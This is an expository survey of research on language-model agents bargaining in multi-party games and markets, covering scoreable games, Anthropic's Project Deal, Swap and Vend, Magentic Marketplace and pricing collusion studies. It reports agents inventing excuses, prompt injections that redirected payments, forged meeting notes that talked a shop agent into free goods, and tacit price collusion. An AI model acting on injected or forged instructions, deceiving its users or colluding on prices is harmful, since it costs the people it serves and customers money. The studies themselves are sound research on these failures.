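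*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that different strategies can lead to similar results. In the study, 216 people, several frontier models and a set of statistical programs played the same bargaining games. People and language models earned similar totals within their groups, but the models made more conservative offers. The statistical programs earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

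Researchers could tell strategy from habit by changing only what the other side values. Suppose one van buyer values fast delivery at $400 and the warranty at $100, and another values them the other way round. An agent with a fixed habit would make both buyers the same offers. An agent that only accommodates would give each buyer what they want most and ask for nothing in return. A strategic agent would also give each buyer what they want most, but would charge for it, so its own profit should rise when it learns which buyer it faces.

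The agent should then bargain repeatedly with an opponent that learns from earlier rounds, because a habit that earns 60% of the surplus from a new opponent may earn much less once that opponent can predict it. Cosentino and colleagues came closest to running the first test, but they used two models from 2025. Each student in PieArena negotiated with GPT-5 only once per case, so the students had little chance to learn its habits.

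## Negotiation among three or more parties

When a buyer and a seller bargain, there is no deal unless both agree. With three parties, two may be able to make a deal without the third. Each negotiator then has to work out what the others want from it and what deals they could make with one another.

The number of possible coalitions grows quickly. Each of *n* parties can be in or out of a group, which gives 2ⁿ groups. Leaving out the empty group and the *n* groups with only one member gives the number of coalitions of two or more:

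2ⁿ − *n* − 1

This is 1 for two parties, 4 for three, 11 for four and 57 for six.

### How the voting rule changes the best offer

Suppose three towns are choosing a plan for a shared water plant, and town A makes the final proposal. The table shows what each town gains compared with having no plant.

| Plan | Town A | Town B | Town C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | −30 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
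| 3 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

Under majority rule, A should propose plan 1, because B also gains from it and two votes are enough. Under unanimity, every town has a veto, so plan 1 fails and A's best proposal is plan 2. But C may threaten to reject plan 2 unless A offers plan 3. If A ignores the threat and C carries it out, all three get nothing, although plan 2 or plan 3 would have helped everyone.

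*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) has language models play games of this kind. Two representatives make counteroffers to an agenda setter, who makes the only final offer, and then all three vote. To choose well, the agenda setter has to count how many parties gain from each plan and pick the best one for itself among those that would get enough votes.

Side deals complicate the vote count. C loses 30 under plan 1, so it could pay B 25 to vote against the plan. B would then get 25 instead of 20, and C would lose 25 instead of 30. But A gains 60 from plan 1, so it can outbid C for B's vote.

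In theory, a proposer can use these calculations to take the whole sum. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol divide a sum by majority vote, with one proposal each, in that order. If Carol's turn comes, she will give Bob a share in return for his vote and leave Alice with nothing. Alice would therefore vote for a second-round proposal that gives her nothing, which lets Bob take everything in that round. Carol expects this, so she would vote for a first-round proposal that gives her nothing, and Alice takes everything.

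People didn't play this way in the laboratory. The first proposer's share didn't depend on whether the order was predictable, and divisions became more equal as the game became more complex. An agent that followed the theory and offered people nothing would probably lose the vote.

### A negotiation with points

Most research on language models in multi-party talks builds on a classroom exercise called a scoreable game. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted it for six LLM agents. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen and negotiates with a ministry, the city's governor, an environmental group, a workers' union and neighbouring cities.

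The parties must settle five issues, each with three to five options, which gives 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option, up to a total of 100 points, and a secret minimum score for the deal. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have vetoes. Only 5 of the 57 coalitions can therefore pass a deal: all six parties, or everyone except one of the four without a veto. In the base game, 55 of the 720 deals pass and 12 meet all six minimums.

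The company opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns in random order, four each, and see only the last six messages. Finally, the company proposes an official deal. GPT-4, playing Eventix, scored a draft of that deal and then revised it.

| Issue | Draft | Points | Revision | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | £1.5 billion | 29 | £2 billion | 35 |
| Location | Onshore | 0 | Onshore | 0 |
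| Environment | Enhance it | 0 | Enhance it | 0 |
| Compensation to other cities | £200 million | 10 | £100 million | 15 |
| Ratio of union to other workers | 2:1 | 5 | 2:1 | 5 |
| Total | | 44 | | 55 |

Eventix's minimum is 55, so GPT-4 was right to reject its own draft, and it added the scores correctly. Its strategy is more doubtful, because most of the extra money comes from the ministry, which has a veto. Removing the preference for union workers would have raised the draft's score to 56 and mainly hurt the union, whose agreement isn't needed for a deal to pass. Whether the other parties would have accepted that change depends on their secret scores.

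GPT-4 sometimes misstated its minimum score. In one game it calculated a score of 49, wrote that this was below its minimum of 55, and in the next sentence gave its minimum as 49.

With the best prompt tested, groups of GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%. GPT-3.5, which did best with a different prompt, managed 20% and 8%. Much of the difference came from arithmetic. GPT-3.5's proposals fell below the proposer's own minimum 19% of the time, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4's. One weak negotiator could also lower the whole group's success rate, which fell to 50% when GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played the other five parties.

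Removing the prompt's instruction to infer what the other parties wanted also lowered GPT-4's success rate, from 81% to 60%.

A program computes these rates by comparing each final deal with the six minimums. The parties don't vote on the deal, so an agent might have rejected one that met its minimum or accepted one that didn't. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) changes the rules so that the parties vote on each proposal, and the first to pass is final.

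### Repeating the games with more models

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the base game with 14 models, playing 20 games with each. They also wrote a simple baseline program. In it, each party in turn takes a deal that has already been proposed and improves it for itself, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until the deal meets that party's minimum.

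| Player | Passing deals | Deals that satisfied all six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original study) | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% |
| Simple program | 63% | 47% |

The two DeepSeek models, which learned from a larger model to reason at length, came close to solving the base game. None of the other models satisfied all six parties as often as the simple program, which works without language or any understanding of the parties. Many of the models were good at finding a deal that five parties could accept, but not one that all six could.

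The researchers criticise several parts of the original test.

The original study used GPT-4 to judge how often agents revealed their secret scores, and reported a rate of 25% for GPT-3.5. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that most leaks in their own runs came from a software fault. If a model omitted the tags that mark its public answer, the program showed the model's private notes to all the agents. After they fixed this, the leak rate fell from 69% to zero for Llama-3-8B and from 45% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. However, their new check detects only leftover formatting tags, so it would miss an agent that told the others its score.

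The original study tested prompts with only some combinations of its four reasoning steps on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, then used the combination that worked best for GPT-4 on the five remaining models. The new study tested all 16 combinations on two models. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% and was highest with none of the steps, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. A prompt chosen to suit GPT-4 may therefore have made other models look worse than they were.

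When scoring, the original software lowered the company's minimum by 10 points in every game. If the company's final proposal was unreadable, it used the last readable one instead. Both choices tend to raise the success rate, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable.

A model's rank depended on which version of the game it played. Mistral-Small's final deal passed in 80% of base games but in none of the games in another version. All five versions are about construction projects. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) draws on real negotiations instead.

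### Greedy players and saboteurs

Abdelnabi and colleagues also told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. A saboteur scores higher if there is no deal. Its prompt suggests isolating one party by pushing for options that party opposes but the others might support. The other agents don't know that anyone has these instructions. The table compares the success rates for GPT-4 with those in the reproduction.

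| Players | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All willing to compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Everyone greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur that chooses its own target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

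A greedy company does the most consistent damage, which makes sense because it has a veto and writes the final deal. Most of the other effects were not replicated. GPT-4o mini reached more passing deals with a saboteur than without one. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single stubborn party may prompt the rest to compromise earlier. With 20 games in each condition, many of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

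The effects on individual parties were more consistent across the two studies. In both, greedy agents kept higher scores, and the saboteur's assigned target ended up with a lower score. Counting agreements would miss this harm, because a coalition can reach a deal by leaving one party worse off.

### Trading with two possible partners

A third party can affect a negotiation even without a vote, because it offers the others an alternative. In the Google DeepMind study *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, three players trade coloured chips, each starting with ten of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player privately values the other colours at between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Players take turns proposing a swap, for nine turns in total. If both other players accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade.

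The 216 people played in groups of three. Groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and the statistical programs, which are Bayesian agents, had the same starting chips and values. Each Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every combination of values that its opponents might have. Suppose it offers two green chips, worth $1 in total, for four blue ones. If an opponent refuses, the agent rules out every combination in which that opponent values a blue chip at less than $0.25. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected profit.

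In the version with three colours, GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest possible total gain and people achieved 59%. Across the three versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved only 42% to 45%.

People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model readily accepted, but accepting early could block a better trade later. In one game, a player gave up nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left.

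The Bayesian agents assumed that opponents accept any profitable trade. This was true because they played only against copies of themselves, and it gave them an advantage they wouldn't have in a real market. The groups were never mixed, so we don't know how much people or Bayesian agents would have taken from GPT-4o. Both language models date from mid-2024.

### Finding the buyer who will pay most

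Competition between buyers should help a seller. In the bicycle sale, any price from 60 to 100 was possible. If a second buyer will pay up to 90, the seller has no reason to accept less than 90 from the first, even though the second buyer ends up with nothing. To benefit, the seller has to find out what each buyer would pay.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one seller and three buyers in separate private chats. The buyers' maximum prices were about half the list price, about three quarters of it, and slightly above it. Every buyer opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, so the opening offers revealed almost nothing about these maximums. The seller could send at most three messages to each buyer and seven in total, too few to bargain fully with all three.

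The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between cost and list price the seller captured when it made a deal.

| Seller | Buyers contacted | Deal rate | Deals made with the richest buyer | Gap captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 2.94 | 68.0% | 38.2% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 1.74 | 65.3% | 42.9% | 11.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6, reasoning | 2.20 | 63.8% | 48.4% | 12.8% |
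| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 2.38 | 53.9% | 35.5% | 19.2% |

Liu and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to explore, in which models fixate on the best current bid instead of looking for a better buyer. In one game, an untrained Qwen3-30B seller with a cost of $18.75 talked only to the first buyer and sold for $19.00, although another buyer would have paid up to $40.11.

GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, by contrast, contacted nearly every buyer, but it sold to the richest in only 38.2% of its deals, little better than picking one of the three at random. It had trouble either telling the buyers apart or holding out long enough for the richest to raise its bid. The buyers' replies contained enough information to identify the richest, since a small model trained for the task found that buyer in 99.5% of its deals.

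Most models avoided the poorest buyer but settled for the middle one. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning made 61.6% of its deals with the middle buyer. That buyer's offer can look good enough when the seller has no information about what the richest buyer would pay.

A second test shows that finding the right buyer isn't enough either. Five buyers chose their own opening offers, and the richest buyer made the highest one 63.7% of the time. GPT-5.1 without reasoning mostly talked to one buyer and sold to the richest in 69.1% of deals, but it captured only 26.2% of the gap. With high reasoning, it contacted 3.83 buyers on average and sold to the richest in only 46.5% of deals, but it captured 42.1% of the gap. Talking to more buyers may have given it more chances to get a good price, even when it didn't sell to the richest.

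### From one buyer and one seller to whole markets

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, compared bilateral talks between one buyer and one seller with markets in which several buyers, several sellers or both compete. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rental. Agents see pictures of the product and negotiate price as well as terms such as delivery time.

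AgenticPay scores a valid deal in round *t* by

score = 0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4*r*_b*r*_s)

Here *r*_b and *r*_s are the buyer's and seller's gains, each divided by the largest possible joint gain. A deal scores 100 if it achieves that joint gain and splits it evenly in the first round.

| Model | Bilateral | Larger markets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.3 | 40.6 | −6.7 |
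| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.3 | 34.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.9 | 23.2 | −7.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 31.5 | 20.0 | −11.5 |
| Average | 36.4 | 30.7 | −5.7 |

Every model scored lower in the larger markets, but the changes for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are small enough that they could be due to chance. Part of the average drop may come from the scoring formula, which rewards even splits, although competition should produce uneven ones. If a second buyer would pay 90 for the bicycle, a skilled seller gets at least 90 from the first. A price of 90 gives the seller three quarters of the gain and scores 80, while a less skilled seller who accepted 80 would score 100. In larger markets, the formula also divides by the gain of the best possible pair, so any other pair loses points even if it bargains perfectly.

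A test that removed part of the agents' scaffold provides stronger evidence that larger markets are harder. Agents normally write down their best guess of the other side's limit and tactics before each message. Without this step, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell by 3.5 points in bilateral talks and 5.7 points in larger markets. Keeping track of opponents seems to matter more when there are several, at least for this model.

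Low scores in bilateral talks are the bigger problem. Across all tasks, the agents usually reached a deal, but the average deal left 33% to 43% of the possible joint gain unrealised.

### Simple programs in a long game

The programs that beat language models at trading chips relied on heavy calculation, but much simpler ones can do well too. Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, adapted a card game in which four players collect sets of four matching animals. On each turn, a player auctions a card or challenges an opponent for an animal they both own. In a challenge, the player lays money cards face down, and some of these cards are worth zero. The opponent can accept the hidden money and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. The final score is

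score = (total value of completed sets) × (number of completed sets)

Three sets worth a total of 1,250 therefore score 3,750, while the two most valuable sets, worth a total of 1,800, score 3,600. The money from an auction goes to the player who ran it, so overpaying also helps a rival win later auctions.

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive models and three rule-based programs. Gemini 3 Flash came first, winning 72.9% of its games. TrackerAgent, which remembers the cards and the amount of money each opponent has shown, ranked above the other six models. SetRaceAgent, which just tries to complete sets, ranked above five of the seven models, and the cautious EconomyAgent ranked above only two.

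The models had the same information as TrackerAgent in their prompts but often failed to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent so much in auctions that it once began a challenge with no money, so an opponent could beat it with the smallest coin. It earned 0.23 points for each coin it spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. Six of the seven models sometimes bid more than they had, which none of the programs did.

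DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. It may have treated its own bid as a rival's, but this is hard to tell because the programs also often raised their own bids, and an auction ended only when everyone passed in the same round.

The models used little reasoning and had to read the state of the game from text, while the programs received exact data. The experiment is therefore evidence about agents that are cheap to run, and it doesn't show how the best agents would perform. Players also couldn't talk to each other, so they had no way to form an alliance.

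### Alliances without binding promises

Negotiation is central to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that players negotiate in private pairs and that their promises are not binding. A player must decide whom to support, whom to believe and when to break an agreement. This is much harder than finding a deal that five parties can accept, because an ally can change sides after the talks end.

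*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, and evaluated 16 of them. Models with as few as 24 billion parameters could play a game through to a win. Selected models played France 20 times against the same opponents. Each model's score was the sum of the year it survived to, the number of supply centres (a type of territory) it held, and a bonus for winning early. A good score can therefore come from sound military moves as well as skilful negotiation.

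An earlier system, Cicero, played Diplomacy at a human level in 2022. But as Müller and Müller point out, it relied on search and training built for the game, so its success isn't evidence about general-purpose models. The tests from 2025 don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

Research on coalitions of agents doesn't always involve bargaining. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models agents that form teams to carry out tasks. It assumes that each agent cares only about who is in its own team. This assumption is reasonable for a team of programmers, but it doesn't fit the three towns, because Town C can lose 30 from a deal between A and B.

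### Whether more parties make agreement harder

An experiment to answer this question should change only the number of parties. The five-buyer test also changed the buyers' budgets, their opening offers and the number of messages. AgenticPay's larger markets also change the standard for a perfect score.

Abdelnabi and colleagues came closest by removing some of the six parties while keeping the same issues, scores and descriptions. The table shows how often the final deal satisfied all the remaining parties.

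| Parties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 4 | 81% | 20% |
| 5 | 66% | 10% |
| 6 | 33% | 8% |

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found the same trend with GPT-4o mini. But each added party has its own minimum that the deal must meet, so fewer of the 720 deals remain acceptable to everyone. The success rate would therefore fall even if the agents negotiated just as well.

Which parties join also matters. The three-party game had the company, the ministry and a party opposed to the project. The fourth and fifth parties stood to benefit from the project. GPT-4's largest drop, from 66% to 33%, came when the sixth party joined. This was the environmental group, whose demands usually conflict with the company's. A better-controlled experiment would lower the minimums as parties join, to keep the number of acceptable deals the same, and would add the parties in a different order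 each time.

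## Markets where agents act for people

In most of the tests described so far, a program gave each agent exact values for every possible deal. An agent that buys or sells for a real person has to learn those values from the person, often in a short conversation. It then has to find someone to deal with and agree on a price. Finally, the person has to judge whether the agent did well.

Suppose a buyer who needs a bicycle for commuting values a commuter bicycle at $100 and a racing bicycle at $75, and each seller would accept $60. An agent that knows these values and splits the surplus evenly buys the commuter bicycle for $80, and the buyer gains $20. If the agent never learned about the commute, it might buy the racing bicycle instead. An even split would then set the price at $67.50, and the buyer would gain only $7.50. If the agent also bargains weakly and pays $72, the gain falls to $3.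 The buyer may still be satisfied, because the bicycle cost less than it was worth to them and they don't know what the seller would have accepted.

### Sixty-nine people and four parallel markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) followed deals through all these steps with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

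The agents traded on Slack, an office chat program. Software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language, and their owners couldn't step in.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only run A was real, but the participants didn't know this until they had answered a survey about all four. In that run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The participants then met to exchange the goods.

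### What a short conversation leaves out

One participant's agent judged his taste well but, lacking the information that he already owned a particular snowboard, bought him the same one. Agents also invented details to fill gaps. While arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and gave an invented house move as the reason.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much agents miss about people's preferences. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

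Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents put about 27 in the right order, while a random ranking would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But an agent that swapped one of these books for another it ranked higher would leave its owner with the book they liked less about 39% of the time.

The agents traded well with the information they had. The market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners. This problem is probably smaller for standard goods, such as printer paper, than for books.

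What a person tells an agent can also make it bargain worse. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, negotiate over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price.

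Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, although the prompt always told them to get the lowest possible price. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But some buyers with the largest budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, although the prompt said not to do so unless necessary. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models avoided this mistake.

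### Choosing whom to buy from

The agent must also find the right seller. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to test this. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 restaurants or building contractors, asked them questions, received proposals and paid. Each customer wanted certain items as well as features such as parking or live music. The customer's gain was

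gain = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *P* is the price and *V* is twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer whose order costs $11 on average gains $11 by paying that price at a suitable restaurant, but loses $11 by paying it at one without the required parking.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain when the search returned the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries, and worse still when they got more results. When the first search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

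Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but in the contractor market it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

These rates don't measure how much customers lost. In a related test of search order, the businesses were identical, so an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. Customers lose when an agent takes the first offer and a better one arrives later. This habit also gives businesses a reason to invest in replying faster instead of lowering their prices.

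Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer search results lead agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor proposal. This can't be the whole explanation, because most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. They may also have chosen the wrong businesses to contact, like the sellers who settled for the middle buyer in the three-buyer test.

Some businesses tried to manipulate customers' agents by putting made-up awards, fake customer reviews or prompt injections (text written to look like instructions to the model) in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Prompt injection often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the agents used GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B.

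### What a weaker agent costs

Anthropic assigned models at random in two of Project Deal's runs, so it could estimate what a person lost by having Haiku instead of Opus. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
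| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four runs and compare prices for the same item. In one case, a seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. The average price across all deals was $20.05, so the typical price advantage was about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers.

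The models were assigned at random, but they chose their own deals, so these estimates may include more than the effect of haggling. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its higher prices came from its choice of partner, though the person it represents gets the same money either way.

Zhu and colleagues also found that weaker agents cost their users money, mostly when selling. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was more than $1 million, so the results mainly reflect a few expensive properties and may not apply to used household goods.

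Buyers in the same study also sometimes exceeded their budgets, and sellers sometimes sold below cost.

| Model | Buyer exceeded budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
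| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. In some of these cases, the budget was also below the seller's cost, so the right outcome was no deal. People with little money to spare therefore faced the greatest risk of overspending.

An agent that gets good prices may still be worse at keeping to a limit. o3 was the best negotiator overall but exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o mini. Some of these breaches could be measurement errors, because GPT-4o extracted the agreed prices from the conversations.

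### Whether instructions can make up the difference

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, while others told them to start low and bargain hard. Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After allowing for this, the difference shrank to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more. Both of these remaining differences could be due to chance.

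The agents followed at least some of their instructions. One participant asked his agent to negotiate in the style of an unlucky cowboy, and it did so throughout.

This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter, because participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ in other ways. Anthropic also notes a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' results. Project Swap provides a better test because the researchers re-ran each of its trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions. Anthropic again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

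### Why the losers may not notice

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.217 points higher for Opus's deals, also on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.378).

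They also ranked the four sets of items that their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. But with 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The data are consistent with either a moderate preference for Opus or no preference.

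People could plausibly have missed the difference. Both $18 and $21 may seem fair for a used lamp, and a fairness rating doesn't measure whether another agent could have got more. Participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, but the runs also differed in which items changed hands, so getting a favourite item could easily have mattered more to them than a few dollars. Someone using an agent in an ordinary market would see only one result, so they would have even less to compare.

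The pilot has other limits. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made both models, and they traded with colleagues in a friendly market. Anthropic also sells the models, so it has an interest in showing that agents can trade well and that its stronger model is worth more. Because of the random assignment, the price differences are more convincing than signs of enthusiasm, such as the 46% who said they would pay for a similar service.

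If better agents cost more, people who can afford them may also get better prices. Anthropic warns that this could increase existing inequality, as do Zhu and colleagues. Neither study tested this, because participants didn't choose or pay for their agents.

### Customers who try to get things free

The agents in Project Deal had little reason to cheat one another. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs exposed an agent to people who enjoyed tricking it. The agent, Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, at first using Claude Sonnet 3.7 as its model. It found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on Slack.

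Anthropic reports that customers talked Claudius into many discounts and some free items, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. An employee questioned its 25% staff discount, since almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

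In a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. The models and the scaffold both changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor helped.

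Anthropic also added a second agent, built on the same model, as Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite the manager.

Claudius was still easy to fool in the improved shop. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that his part of the company had voted on a name for the new manager. Claudius then announced that someone called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's staff had to intervene.

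The losses were worse at *The Wall Street Journal*, where nearly 70 journalists took part. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its supposed communist roots and then with forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its manager's authority. Claudius also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

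Tests that measure exploitability only by price would not detect the forged-notes trick. An agent can correctly compare every offer with its limit and still lose money if someone persuades it that the limit no longer applies. Newer models make money in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but this doesn't show how they would handle dozens of journalists competing to get free goods.

### When selling agents stop competing

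Agents that bargain badly can still harm customers by keeping prices high. Suppose two shops sell the same product. If both charge a high price, each earns $50 a week, and if both charge a low price, each earns $30. If only one charges the low price, it earns $80 and the other earns $10. In a single week, each shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

Over many weeks, the shops may do better by keeping prices high. If one price cut leads to low prices from then on, the shop that makes it gains $30 once and then loses $20 every week. With a weekly discount factor δ, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

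20δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 30, so δ ≥ 0.6

Economists call collusion tacit when firms respond only to public information such as prices, and explicit when they communicate privately. To detect collusion, *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) calculates two benchmarks, the equilibrium price and the higher monopoly price that a single owner of all the products would charge.

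In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models collude in this way. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), their agents charged more than the competitive price although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, and when the researchers inserted such thoughts into the agents' reasoning, prices rose. This makes it more likely that worry about retaliation helped cause the high prices.

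The outcome also depends on which agents are competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of patient agents using the same model kept prices 22% higher with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% higher with a more recent closed model. Most differences between the agents weakened the effect, as when one was patient and the other cared mainly about immediate profit. A difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

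Agents that bargain poorly can still collude, because a colluding seller only has to see a public price and avoid undercutting it, while a good negotiator has to work out the other side's private limit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which simple learning programs that knew only their own past profits also reached prices above the competitive level. They punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. Trading agents likewise herded into the same tokens without exchanging messages.

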